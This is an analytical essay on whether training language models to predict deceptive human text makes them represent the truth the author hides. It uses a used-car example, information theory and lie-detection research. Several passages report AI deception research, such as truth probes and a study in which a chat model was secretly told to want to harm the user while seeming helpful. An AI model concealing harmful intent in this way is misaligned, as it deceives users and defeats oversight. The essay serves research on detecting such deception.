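# Does predicting deceptive and persuasive text require representing the truth the author hides?

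## Text prediction, deception and the claim in dispute

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting it to give high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. This procedure is called next-token prediction. People wrote most of the collection, and they do not always write what they believe. It includes encyclopaedias and repair manuals, but also war propaganda, perjured testimony and advertisements by sellers who knew what was wrong with their goods. One argument is that a program can predict deceptive text well only by tracking both the facts and the author's intent to misstate them. If so, training on lies would give a model some representation of the truth behind them. Critics reply that a representation of what the author believes would work equally well.

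### How a prediction earns its score

Training needs a penalty for bad predictions, usually log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit for a token given probability 1/2 and 10 bits for one given probability 1/1024.

Suppose a used-car advertisement begins "The car comes with two", and in such advertisements the next word is "keys" 75% of the time and "sets" (of tyres) 25% of the time. A model that gives the two words exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.81 bits. A model that splits them evenly has a loss of 1 bit. An overconfident model that puts 95% on "keys" and 5% on "sets" has an average loss of 1.14 bits, because it loses more than 4 bits each time the word is "sets". Once a model has the frequencies right, it can improve only by using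 more of the earlier text. For example, if the word "winter" appeared two lines earlier, the model should give "sets" a higher probability.

File compression uses the same quantity, because a model that gives a text probability P allows a computer to store that text in about log(1/P) bits. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, which pays people to shrink a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia, relies on this fact. To show why understanding helps, the organisers removed twelve words from a passage on markup languages. Someone with no English could still guess "HTML" and "XML" before "documents" by copying a pattern from earlier in the passage. But filling in "two" before a list of two types takes the concept of counting, and "attribute values" takes some knowledge of markup languages. Understanding that makes the missing words easier to predict reduces the number of bits needed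 to store the text.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, points out that the link between training and compression does not explain why the training objective alone would favour a correct answer over a wrong one that appears equally often and in the same format. The argument about liars is one attempt to explain where a pressure towards truth might come from.

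### Latent variables, representations and probes

A latent variable is a quantity that shapes a text without appearing in it, and that a predictor may infer. The Hutter Prize organisers give keyboard layout as an example. Some national keyboards swap y and z, so typists in different countries make different errors. A compressor that picks up the link between an article's subject and its typing errors will compress the articles better, although no article states which keyboard its writer used.

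An author's state of mind is a more complex latent variable. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Jacob Andreas, 2022) describes a writer who has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something based on them, and produces text. A model receives only the text. Andreas imagines a text that opens by promising the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs some ability to predict what else a person with that belief would believe, even though the belief is false and presumably rare in the training text. A latent variable can also be as simple as a single bit. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses toy texts that each make two statements, and one hidden bit determines whether both are correct or both are random. That bit is a truthfulness variable, a latent variable for how reliably a passage's author states the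 truth.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which successive layers update before the last layer turns them into probabilities. Researchers say that a model represents a variable when they can recover the variable's value from these activations. For example, *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* uses the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." to try to recover the proposition that Greg works as a nurse. Such a method recovers the world as the text describes it, which may differ from the real world.

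A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads from a model's activations whether a statement is true. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* describes the standard method. Researchers run labelled true and false statements through the model and record the activations at the last token of each, because only those activations can reflect the whole sentence. They then train the classifier to predict the labels from these activations. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* describes a related design in which the model poses as an honest person and then as a dishonest person, with the same true statement about blue whales both times. A probe trained on that contrast therefore picks up something about the speaker rather than the truth of the sentence.

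### One car and five advertisements

Suppose a woman is selling a nine-year-old hatchback. Four years ago, under its previous owner, the car hit a crash barrier and a garage straightened the frame. She bought it a year later and found the garage's invoice in the glovebox. The table shows several things she could write about the car, and adds two sellers who know less than she does.

| Case | What the seller writes | What the seller believes | Is the wording true? |
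|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "This car has never been in an accident." | The car was in a collision | No |
| Misleading true statement | "No accidents in my three years of ownership." | The car was in a collision | Yes |
| Selective omission | New tyres, full service record, nothing about the collision | The car was in a collision | Yes |
| Sincere mistake (she never found the invoice) | "This car has never been in an accident." | The car was never in a collision | No |
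| Bullshit (a dealer pastes the line into every listing) | "Accident-free, drives like new." | Nothing either way; the dealer has not checked | No, as it happens |

Text is deceptive when its author is trying to make readers believe something the author does not believe, whether or not the sentences are false. The author can do this with a lie, a misleading statement or an omission. A hidden fact is something the author knows or believes but denies, distorts or leaves out. The author's intent covers both what she wants readers to believe and whether she believes it herself.

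The definition depends on belief because the lie and the sincere mistake are the same sentence, so factual error cannot distinguish them. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a cross-linguistic study of deception in text, makes the same distinction. It tells AI judges to count authors as deceptive if they intentionally state what they know to be untrue, or deliberately misrepresent their thoughts, feelings, intentions or actions. The judges must also allow for authors with false beliefs, and so put intention ahead of accuracy. *Tall Tales at Different Scales*, which studies lying by language models, also defines belief before it defines lying.

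A writer can also state a truth that she believes is false. Suppose the invoice was for a different car, and the woman, wrongly believing that hers has crashed, writes that it never has. Her sentence is true, but her advertisement is still deceptive. *Truthful AI* describes lying as "the use of verbal falsehoods to deceive", and by that description she has not lied, though some philosophers would say that she has. She would have written the same words if the invoice had been for her car.

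Deceptive omission is harder to identify, because every car advertisement leaves out nearly everything about the car. A seller's silence about a past collision is deceptive if she wants buyers to assume a clean history, but not if she thinks nobody cares about an old repair. Much persuasive writing, from campaign leaflets to lawyers' briefs, works by choosing which true things to mention, so the argument has to cover omission as well as outright lies.

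"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to truth. A liar has to keep track of the facts to steer readers away from them, whereas a bullshitter ignores them. The dealer's listing is technically deceptive under the definition above, since he wants buyers to believe something he does not believe himself. But he has no belief about the collision to hide, so a model that inferred everything about him would still learn nothing about the car. Some sales copy and propaganda is surely like this, and the argument doesn't apply to it.

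### The argument in steps

1. Some of the text that models train on is deceptive: its authors believed one thing and wrote so that readers would believe another.
2. What such an author writes next depends on the hidden fact and on the intent, so a predictor that infers both can reach a lower log loss than one that infers only one of them, or neither.
3. Training pushes a sufficiently capable model to represent whatever lowers its log loss.
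4. The hidden fact is usually a fact about the world, because people who deceive mostly know what they are hiding.
5. Therefore a model that predicts deceptive text well represents the truth that the author hides, and represents it separately from what the author writes.

The main objection is that an author's words depend on what the author believes, so a model that represents those beliefs would not predict the text any better by also representing the facts. Such a model could predict what every liar in its training text writes while representing only what people believe.

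### Where the argument comes from

In 2022, Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made the claim closest to the second premise. Burns reasoned that if what a writer has said so far is true, what they say next is probably true as well. A model that infers whether the text it has processed is true should therefore predict the rest better, much as inferring the mood of a film review helps it predict the closing lines. Burns offered this as an intuition and hoped that it would carry over to models that know more than people do.

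But the speaker in Burns's examples is truthful. A truthfulness variable encodes how far to trust a speaker in general. To predict what the woman with the hatchback will say, it would also help to infer which particular fact she is avoiding, which is more demanding.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, reported a broader version of the idea in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023. He credited Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the remark that text is the shadow of the causal processes that produced it, and that learning to predict text means learning to predict those processes. According to Miessler's *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model*, Sutskever had given his own explanation of how language models come to model the world that March, at Nvidia's GTC conference. In the case of a dishonest advertisement, a collision leads to an invoice, the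 invoice leads the advertiser to a belief, and the belief and a motive lead the advertiser to write a sentence. Sutskever's remark doesn't specify how many of these earlier steps a predictor has to model.

Yudkowsky's essay also distinguishes predicting human errors from imitating them. An actress playing an error-prone person has to work out which errors that person would make, but she doesn't have to be prone to them herself. Similarly, a model could predict what a liar or a fool would say without believing the falsehood. A reader replied that the essay shows only that the *training task* is prediction, not what kind of thing the trained model is. That reply bears on the third premise, which is an inference from what training rewards to what the model ends up containing.

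A much older precursor is *The C-Prize* (Bowery, 2005), which proposed a prize for compressing a large body of text, on the grounds that anyone who can predict what a person will say has modelled that person's mental processes. In the discussion that followed, Bowery argued for using Wikipedia's complete edit history, about ten times the size of the current articles, because it would help in "ferreting out how various points of view bias content" and so lead to an AI that could take into account who was asserting what. Matt Mahoney, a specialist in text compression, doubted that the edits would add much, since nearly identical texts are easy to compress. Bowery discussed bias and sources, but not authors who knowingly write falsehoods.

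In *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (December 2023), Roger Dearnaley notes that a competent liar has to keep an internally consistent false story separate from their real beliefs, and preferably also model the thoughts of the people they want to fool. Language models have millions of examples to learn this from. Dearnaley concludes that a deceitful AI assistant would probably reuse machinery it had learned from human liars, which gives researchers a chance to detect the deceit as it happens. This is a different claim from the one in dispute, but we have found no earlier or more explicit statement of the full argument, from predicting liars and propagandists to representing the truth.

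Burns's practical aim was to find out what a model knows from its activations, without relying on its answers or on human-supplied labels. A label-free method might search for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. It can succeed only if the activations contain a representation of truth. If learning to predict liars produces one, a probe could in principle read it even when the model's output is false. If models track only what people believe, the probe may instead find "commonly believed" or "believed by person X", two of the stand-ins for truth that *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* lists, and it would then be wrong wherever people are wrong. High accuracy does not show which of these a probe has found. The blogger philosophybear, in *Lie detection and language models*, fitted a regression to the activations of a small model trained only to predict text and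 got 139 of 159 pairs of statements right, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a model hundreds of times larger, got 110 when asked directly. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that the internal states of AI agents distinguish honest from deceptive outcomes well before the decisive act. Both results show that activations hold usable information about honesty or truth, but that information could come from a representation of the speaker's beliefs as well as from a representation of the facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a change of context easily modifies what a language model believes, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Reading a belief from a model's activations therefore does not establish whose belief it is.

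## How a hidden fact shapes what a deceiver writes

The second premise of the argument requires the hidden fact to affect what the deceiver writes. If the woman selling the hatchback would have written the same advertisement with or without the collision, no predictor could learn anything about the collision from it. The collision gives her a belief, her goal makes that belief inconvenient, she guesses what buyers know and can check, and then she picks her words. Each of these steps can leave evidence of the collision in the advertisement, but the collision's influence can also end at any of them.

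### From the collision to the advertisement

The seller knows about the collision only because she found the invoice in the glovebox. If she had never found it, she would deny the collision in good faith, and her denial would be the same as if the collision had never happened. But she might still mention elsewhere in her advertisement that the front tyres wear unevenly or that one door is a slightly different red, and a reader who knows cars could infer the collision from that. So a fact can shape a text through the author's beliefs about the fact's effects, even when the author has no correct belief about the fact itself.

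A seller who knows her car was in a collision cares about that fact only if it gets in the way of something she wants. If she hopes to get the full price, she has to keep buyers from learning the car's history, but if she is selling it for parts, she can mention the bent frame in passing.

Her wording depends on what she thinks buyers can check as well as on what she is hiding. If any buyer can look up the registration number in a public record of insurance claims, a flat denial is risky, and "No accidents in my three years of ownership" is safer because the record won't contradict it. If no such record exists, she may prefer the flat denial. Convention then removes many of the remaining clues to what she is hiding, because car advertisements are short and honest sellers use the same stock phrases as dishonest ones.

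A feature of the text is a trace of the hidden fact if authors are more likely to write it when the fact is true than when it's false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the cars on a website crashed before their current owners bought them. If 15% of the people selling those cars say only that the car hasn't crashed while they've owned it, and 3% of other sellers do, then that wording is five times as likely given an earlier crash, and it raises the probability of one from 10% to about 36%. The wording also points to a particular kind of problem. General vagueness about the car's past might suggest that the seller is hiding something, but it fits a wound-back odometer as well as a crash.

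Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, formally model the last step. Their seller knows several yes-or-no facts about a house, and can state each one correctly, state it falsely or leave it out. With five facts there are 32 possible houses and 243 possible messages. Their listener is naive, and assigns a high probability, say 95%, to anything the seller states. A listener who starts at 50% on whether the house has a garage moves to 95% if the seller says it has one, and stays at 50% if the seller doesn't mention it. Someone who knows how sellers behave can do better, because sellers don't choose at random what to leave out.

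Different deceivers leave different traces because they mislead in different ways. The communication researcher Steven McCornack roughly classified these ways in his 1992 information manipulation theory. As *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* summarises it, deceivers break one or more of the norms that readers expect writers to keep: giving enough information, telling the truth, staying relevant and being clear. Liars break the norm of truth, marketers tend to give too little information, and propagandists often change the subject. A trickster who builds a false story out of true parts fits the scheme less well, since each part may be true, relevant and clear.

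### The liar

Details make an invented account sound honest, but an investigator could check them. *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) explains that a liar can avoid this problem by supplying details that nobody can check. In its example, a man in a park drops his last cigarette on the wet grass when a rabbit startles him. The psychologists Nahari, Vrij and Fisher based a lie detection method on this idea in 2014, predicting that truth tellers give more verifiable details than liars. Coders count the details of what the writer reports seeing, hearing or doing, and when and where. They mark a detail as verifiable if an identifiable person was there, or if something like a bank card or a security camera would have recorded it.

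In one of the original experiments, liars stole an exam on a university campus while truth tellers went about their normal business. After being warned that the interviewer would look for verifiable details, everyone wrote a statement claiming to have done only normal business. Truth tellers gave 17.9 verifiable details on average and liars gave 7.0, a difference of 1.14 standard deviations. Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment with 72 people in Amsterdam, registering their predictions in advance, and found a difference of only 0.49 standard deviations. In both experiments, the total number of details, verifiable or not, separated the groups better than the number of verifiable details did.

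The wider literature supports the smaller figure. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach*, a meta-analysis, finds a difference of 0.49, and Palena, Caso and colleagues, in *The Verifiability Approach*, find 0.42 across 1,532 participants. The first also reports a smaller effect when participants had an incentive to appear credible, which liars outside the laboratory nearly always have. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, convert a difference of 0.49 into an accuracy of 59.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The total number of details distinguishes lies from truths about as accurately. Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Complications, Common Knowledge Details and Self-handicapping Strategies and Veracity*, call it the best of the frequently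 studied verbal cues, with a difference of 0.55, which converts to 61% by the same formula.

A thin alibi suggests that the writer was not where he claims to have been, but not that he was stealing an exam. The need to stay consistent leaves more specific traces, because a lie limits what the liar can write afterwards. The woman selling the hatchback has denied any accident, so she can't explain why the bonnet is newer than the rest of the car. She may leave out photographs of the underside, insist on "sold as seen", or ask £400 less than similar cars fetch to sell it quickly. Each of these choices is more likely if the car has been in a crash, and together they narrow down what is wrong with it.

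Consistency can also remove the traces of the hidden fact. A perfectly consistent liar writes exactly what an honest owner of an undamaged car would write, so even an ideal predictor can't distinguish the two advertisements.

### The propagandist

Suppose a government newspaper has printed the size of the wheat harvest every October for twenty years. This October it leaves out the figure and prints an article on the heroism of the tractor drivers, along with a paragraph denouncing foreign reports of empty shops in the north as lies. The newspaper has never mentioned empty shops before. A reader with no other source can still guess that the harvest was poor and that people in the north are short of bread.

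Writers seldom answer a charge that nobody has made, so the denial shows that a charge is going around and roughly what it is. But an honest government would deny a false rumour in much the same words. The missing figure is better evidence about the harvest itself, because the newspaper's editors would have been glad to print a good one. However, a predictor can notice that the figure is missing only if it knows what the newspaper usually prints. Someone who read only this October's issue would have no reason to expect a harvest figure.

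The journalist who wrote about the tractor drivers may not know the size of the harvest either. Perhaps an editor knows it and has told the staff what to avoid. The harvest then shapes the article through the editor's belief, and a predictor that considered only what the journalist knew would miss the connection. (If hundreds of newspapers repeat the same claim, a model may simply learn the claim, which is a separate problem.)

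This account of propaganda is based on reasoning about motives, and research on detecting lies does little to test it. Loconte and colleagues excluded studies of fake news and misinformation from their review, treating them as a separate field.

### The marketer

A marketer states only truths and chooses which ones. Economists showed around 1980 that, under certain conditions, staying silent about a product's quality fully reveals it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

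In a hypothetical market, four kinds of hatchback look alike. A car with a straightened frame is worth £1,000, one that has had a milder collision £2,000, one with only scrapes £3,000, and a spotless one £4,000. Each owner knows which kind she has and can attach an inspection report that nobody can fake to her advertisement. Buyers know that the four kinds are equally common. When an advertisement has no report, they offer the average value of the cars whose owners would leave the report out.

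| Owners who stay silent | What buyers offer for a car with no report | Who gains most by attaching a report |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | £2,500 | The owner of the £4,000 car |
| £1,000, £2,000 and £3,000 | £2,000 | The owner of the £3,000 car |
| £1,000 and £2,000 | £1,500 | The owner of the £2,000 car |
| £1,000 only | £1,000 | Nobody |

The owner of the spotless car won't accept £2,500, so she attaches her report. Buyers realise that the silent sellers no longer include those with the best cars and lower their offer to £2,000, which gives the next owner a reason to attach her report, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. Eventually only the owner of the worst car stays silent, and buyers infer that its frame has been straightened. A sceptical buyer also assumes the worst that a partial statement leaves open. If a seller writes "No accidents in my three years of ownership",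 the buyer assumes there was an accident before that.

The argument depends on several assumptions, and a small change to any of them lets sellers hide what they know. Reports must cost little. If one costs £600, the owner of the £2,000 car would be left with £1,400 after attaching it, so she stays silent and takes £1,500, and the process stops a step early. Sellers must know their car's history, and buyers must know that sellers know it. If half of all sellers had no idea, a car with no report would be worth about £2,170 on average, and the owners of the two worst kinds could stay silent and pass for sellers who don't know. Sellers may even avoid finding out, so that nobody can expect a report from them. Buyers must also agree on which cars are better and, most importantly, draw the right conclusion from silence.

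In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested that last assumption with 324 people. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or kept quiet. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. Under full unravelling, everyone with a 2 or more would reveal it. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 did, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet, which earned them more because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Receivers knew that almost nobody reveals a 1, but they underestimated how many people reveal a 2 or a 3.

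Each session lasted 45 rounds, but behaviour reached the predicted full unravelling only when participants learned the true number after every round. Practice alone, taking turns in the two roles, and getting overall statistics on who had revealed what didn't produce it. Disclosure outside the laboratory is also incomplete. Jin and colleagues note that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, that lower-ranked business schools are less likely to display their rankings, and that film studios keep weaker films from critics until release, which audiences don't fully allow for.

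These results are encouraging for a text predictor. Silence is informative if it is more common when the news is bad, as it was in the experiment, even if it doesn't always signal the worst. The hidden numbers had a variance of 0.95, compared with 2 for an even draw from 1 to 5. But a predictor may lack the feedback it needs. Human receivers learned what silence meant by seeing the true number straight afterwards, whereas advertisements rarely come with the facts they omit. A model can learn the connection only if its training text also contains complaints, inspection reports or court records about the same kinds of goods.

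### The trickster

Suppose instead that a trader owns the hatchback. He attaches a photograph of a genuine inspection certificate from the month before the collision. The stamps in the service book are real. The mechanic whose number he gives once examined the car and found it sound. He adds a story about teaching his daughter to drive in it, all of which happened, but in a different car. A buyer who checks these things one by one will find most of them true, because only the dates and the connections between them are false.

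This defeats the verifiability approach, because the trader can safely give checkable details. It also seems to be how people usually lie. Loconte and colleagues cite evidence that liars borrow from similar experiences they really had, and that most lies outside the laboratory are false elements inside mainly true accounts. Yet 64% of the reports in their review were about outright fabrication. The blogger philosophybear tested a word-frequency classifier on a collection of such embedded lies, and it was right 55% of the time. The same kind of classifier was right 67% of the time on a collection of statements in which people misrepresented their feelings. The topics differ, so the comparison is loose, but one would expect embedded lies to be harder to detect.

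If the collision leaves any trace in the trader's advertisement, it will be where what he shows meets what he hides, for example in a photo of a certificate with the date out of the frame. A predictor could use that trace only if it had learned that sellers normally show the date.

### How faint the traces are

Computer classifiers can use every word of a text, not only the psychologists' cues. Loconte and colleagues pooled 3,653 classifiers from 25 years of research on detecting deceptive text and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, which is probably too high for text from a new source. Only 36 of the 289 reports used tasks in which researchers could verify what each person wrote. A quarter of the reports used the same set of reviews, in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so a classifier could do well by learning to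 tell the two groups of writers apart. Testing on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average, and some classifiers fell to chance when the topic changed.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* tried to remove such shortcuts with three collections of short persuasive texts, the DeFaBel corpora, on questions such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps. The researchers chose statements that divided people, so that knowing the usual opinion would not reveal who was lying. In the original German corpus, participants argued for an assigned statement and reported their own belief afterwards. Arguing for a claim can change a person's mind about it, so participants in the later German and English corpora first chose, from ten statements, the one they believed most strongly, then confirmed their choice and gave their reasons. Next they argued once for the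 statement and once for its opposite, in random order. They expected a bonus for convincing arguments and believed that the texts would appear in a public forum. These two later corpora contain 968 German and 804 English texts, half of them deceptive.

None of the dozens of cues the study measured correlated significantly with deception in any of the three DeFaBel corpora, including cues that had done so in older datasets. In one older dataset, where people argued for or against their own opinions on issues such as abortion, truthful texts used "I" more often (a correlation of 0.30) and were longer (0.25). In the English DeFaBel corpus, the correlations were −0.04 and −0.09. The older datasets also differed from one another in which cues correlated with deception.

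The table gives macro F1 scores on topics left out of the classifiers' training data. Macro F1 balances missed lies against false alarms and averages the result over deceptive and truthful texts. Random guessing scores about 0.5, and labeling every text truthful scores about 0.33.

| Method | DeFaBel, English | DeFaBel, later German | Older opinion dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
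| Logistic regression on linguistic cues | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuned language model (BERT family) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B, asked directly | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked directly | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

On the DeFaBel texts, models that researchers asked directly scored below chance because they called the great majority of texts truthful. Longer instructions and worked examples brought the best scores to between 0.53 and 0.57, excluding one score that came from calling every text deceptive. Larger models did little better. All the chat models date from 2024, so stronger ones might find something these missed.

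The study's explanation is that argument is a genre with its own techniques, which a debater uses equally well on either side. A simpler reason may also be that no detail about camels could expose someone who pretends to think they store water, whereas the invoice limits what the woman with the hatchback can safely write. DeFaBel therefore shows that insincerity alone leaves little trace in a short persuasive text, but it isn't a good test of what happens when an author hides an awkward fact about their own affairs.

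A dataset from Miami University comes closer. Eighty people each spoke about someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once pretending the opposite. The hidden fact is how the speaker really feels. Human observers who watched the videos could tell honest statements from dishonest ones 51.8% of the time, barely better than chance. philosophybear's regression, described earlier, worked from the transcripts alone, using the activations of Ministral-3-8B, a base model (one trained only to predict text). It got 74.8% right when judging one statement at a time. On the easier task of picking out the lie from two statements of the same kind by the same speaker, it got 139 of 159 pairs right (87.4%). When it could also use the speaker's other pair, with the lie labeled, it got 94.3% right.

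Only the 74.8% is comparable with the human score, and even that comparison is imperfect because the regression had trained on labelled examples. The dataset has only 318 usable statements, and philosophybear treats the 94.3% as provisional because information about the answers may have leaked into the test. Using word frequencies alone gave 67.3% on single statements, so the activations account for only part of the advantage over human observers.

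The regression also seems to have picked up on the speaker's real feelings rather than on lies as such. When philosophybear trained it on statements of liking and tested it on statements of disliking, it did worse than chance. Honest praise is warmer than fake praise, but honest criticism is colder than fake criticism, so a classifier that has learned to associate warmth with honesty gets the criticism backwards. This supports the argument about text prediction better than a lie detector would have, because it means that the hidden fact itself affected the words. However, the hidden fact here was a feeling, which influences how someone talks much more directly than a repair to a car does.

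Weak traces of a hidden fact can also add up. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave a chat model secret instructions and tested whether a base model could identify them from the output. The test puts a description of the writer, such as "The assistant loves owls", at the top of a transcript and measures how much more probable the text is under the base model than with a rival description. Amram had one version of the chat model love owls and another love trains, and asked both for nothing but sequences of numbers. For a single sequence, the base model gave the owl-lover's output the higher score 62% of the time (chance is 50%). Over 30 sequences this rose to 96%, about what one would expect if each sequence were an independent and equally weak hint.

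In another version, Amram secretly instructed the chat model to want to harm the user but act helpfully, then filtered out every answer that looked suspicious. Across 30 of the remaining answers, the base model correctly ranked this writer against one with no secret instructions 94% of the time. The chat model that had written the answers did worse than chance when asked directly. The result shows that a system trained only to predict text can detect an intention that no single passage gives away. People don't write from a prompt, however, and may leave no comparable pattern.

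### What a predictor can recover

Deceptive texts are probably most informative when the author is unwilling to lie outright and readers expect a particular item. A missing harvest figure or hygiene grade shows what the author is avoiding and roughly how bad the news is. The author must usually know the facts, and the predictor must have learned from enough similar texts what they normally include.

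An outright lie is harder to spot but easy to interpret once spotted, because the hidden fact is usually the opposite of what the liar wrote. If the woman with the hatchback is lying when she writes that it has never been in an accident, then she believes that it has. But the evidence that she is lying is weak. More text from the same person helps. If each of ten statements gave an independent hint as strong as the verifiability cue, a reader could tell honest authors from liars about 78% of the time, up from 60% with one statement. Real statements would add less, because some people are vague even when they are honest. philosophybear's comparisons within a single speaker worked better partly because they cancelled out such habits.

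A hidden fact leaves very little trace in a competent deceiver's writing, in a single paragraph of fluent persuasion, or in the listings of a car dealer who pastes "accident-free" into every one without checking. A model may well represent the fact that camels store fat in their humps, but it will have learned this from sources other than the DeFaBel texts, and the fact doesn't show which of the people who argued that humps store water believed what they wrote.

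## How much a predictor gains from tracking both fact and intent

The traces of a hidden fact can influence training only if they lower a model's log loss, and information theory has an exact formula for how much knowing the fact would lower it. Let X be the next token, C the text before it, and Z a hidden variable, such as whether the hatchback has crashed. The best possible predictor that sees only C has an average loss of H(X | C), the entropy (average unpredictability) of X given C. If someone also tells the predictor the value of Z, its average loss falls to H(X | C, Z). The gain is the difference:

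gain = H(X | C) − H(X | C, Z) = I(X; Z | C)

I(X; Z | C) is the conditional mutual information between X and Z given C. It equals the average of log₂[p(X | C, Z) / p(X | C)], where p(X | C) is the probability that the best predictor assigns to the actual next token given C, and p(X | C, Z) is the probability it assigns to the same token when it is also given Z. The average is never negative, and it is zero if Z adds no information about the next token beyond what C provides.

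This formula is specific to log loss. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) asked how to measure the benefit of extra information under any penalty for bad predictions. They required only that relabelling the outcomes should not increase the measured benefit if the new labels preserve everything the outcomes reveal about the extra information. With three or more possible outcomes, mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, apart from a change of scale, and log loss is the penalty that leads to it.

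### A coin-flip fact and an occasional liar

Suppose half the hatchbacks on a website have crashed, and every advertisement says either "crashed" or "never crashed". Each seller writes the opposite of the truth with probability 0.2, whether or not the car has crashed. Intent here means whether the seller is lying.

| What the predictor knows | Probability it gives to "never crashed" | Average loss | Gain |
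|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Only the intent | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Only the fact | 80% or 20% | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Both | 100% or 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Knowing only the seller's intent doesn't help the predictor guess the claim, because intent determines only whether the claim matches the truth. If the seller is lying, the claim is the opposite of the truth, but the two possible truths are equally likely, so the two possible claims are too. Once the predictor knows the fact, learning the intent removes the remaining 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the claim.

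A model that learned facts but not intent would predict claims better on average than one that learned neither, but it would do worse on lies. If it has learned that a car has never crashed, it loses 0.32 bits when the seller is honest and 2.32 bits when the seller lies. A model that has learned neither loses 1 bit either way.

This result depends on the even odds. If 90% of the cars have never crashed and everything else stays the same, the average loss is 0.83 bits with neither the fact nor the intent, 0.72 with only the fact and 0.47 with only the intent. Intent now reduces the loss more than the fact does, because the predictor can combine it with the base rate of crashes without tracking whether the particular car has crashed.

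What counts as intent matters even more. Real sellers want buyers to believe something in particular, usually that the car is sound, and rarely write the opposite of the truth for its own sake. If a seller will write "never crashed" whatever the car's history, a predictor that tracks this intent can predict those words perfectly without tracking the collision. Tracking the collision can then save bits only by helping to predict the rest of the advertisement.

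Those effects may be small. In the earlier invented example, sellers were five times as likely to vouch only for their own years of ownership if the car had crashed before they bought it. But knowing whether a car had crashed would lower the loss from predicting whether that wording appears by only about 0.015 bits per advertisement. The gain from real deceptive text is probably closer to that than to the full bit in the coin-flip case.

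### Partial knowledge

A predictor is rarely certain of either the fact or the intent. Suppose it is 90% sure that a car has never crashed and 90% sure that the seller is lying, and that these judgements are independent. The seller will write "never crashed" if the car has never crashed and the seller is honest (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), or if the car has crashed and the seller is lying (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). The predictor therefore gives "never crashed" a probability of 18%. Its expected loss is 0.68 bits, only about a third of a bit lower than the one bit it would lose by treating both answers as equally likely.

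The gain almost disappears when the predictor is less confident. If it is 60% sure of the fact and 60% sure of the author's intent, it gives "never crashed" a probability of 48%, and its expected loss is 0.999 bits. Verbal cues, as described earlier, allow about 60% accuracy on a single statement. A model therefore needs good evidence about both the fact and the intent to gain much from combining them, unless it can add up small gains over a long text.

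### From useful to represented

All these figures assume that someone tells the predictor whether the hatchback has crashed. A language model has to infer this from the advertisement or from what it stored during training, and the formula doesn't measure the value of that inference. If the advertisement contained enough clues to settle the question, the best predictor would gain 0 bits from being told about the collision, because it would already have made full use of the clues.

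The loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, not on how it computes them. One model might infer that the car is probably sound and the seller is probably lying, and combine the two to give "never crashed" a probability of 18%. Another might have learned only that 18% of advertisements with similar wording go on to say "never crashed". Both would have the same loss, but only the first would represent the fact.

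*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) calls a summary of the earlier text "predictive sufficient" if the correct probabilities for the next token depend on that text only through the summary. Anything else about the earlier text is irrelevant to the loss. For the next word in the advertisement, the single number 18% is sufficient. Hong also proves that applying an invertible linear transformation to a model's activations and reversing it in the last layer leaves every probability unchanged. So even when a model represents the fact, the loss alone gives no reason to expect the fact and the intent to occupy separate directions in the activations.

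It is easy to overlook this gap. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, write the probability of the next token x after the text h as a sum over possible hidden states z, such as the cards that poker players hold:

p(x | h) = Σ p(x | z, h) p(z | h)

They conclude that a model must carry information at least as strong as p(z | h), the probabilities of the hidden states. The sum is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because different probabilities for the hidden states can lead to the same prediction. If the seller is honest and the car is equally likely to have crashed or not, the probability that the seller says "never crashed" is 50%. It is also 50% if the car has definitely crashed and the seller is equally likely to lie or tell the truth.

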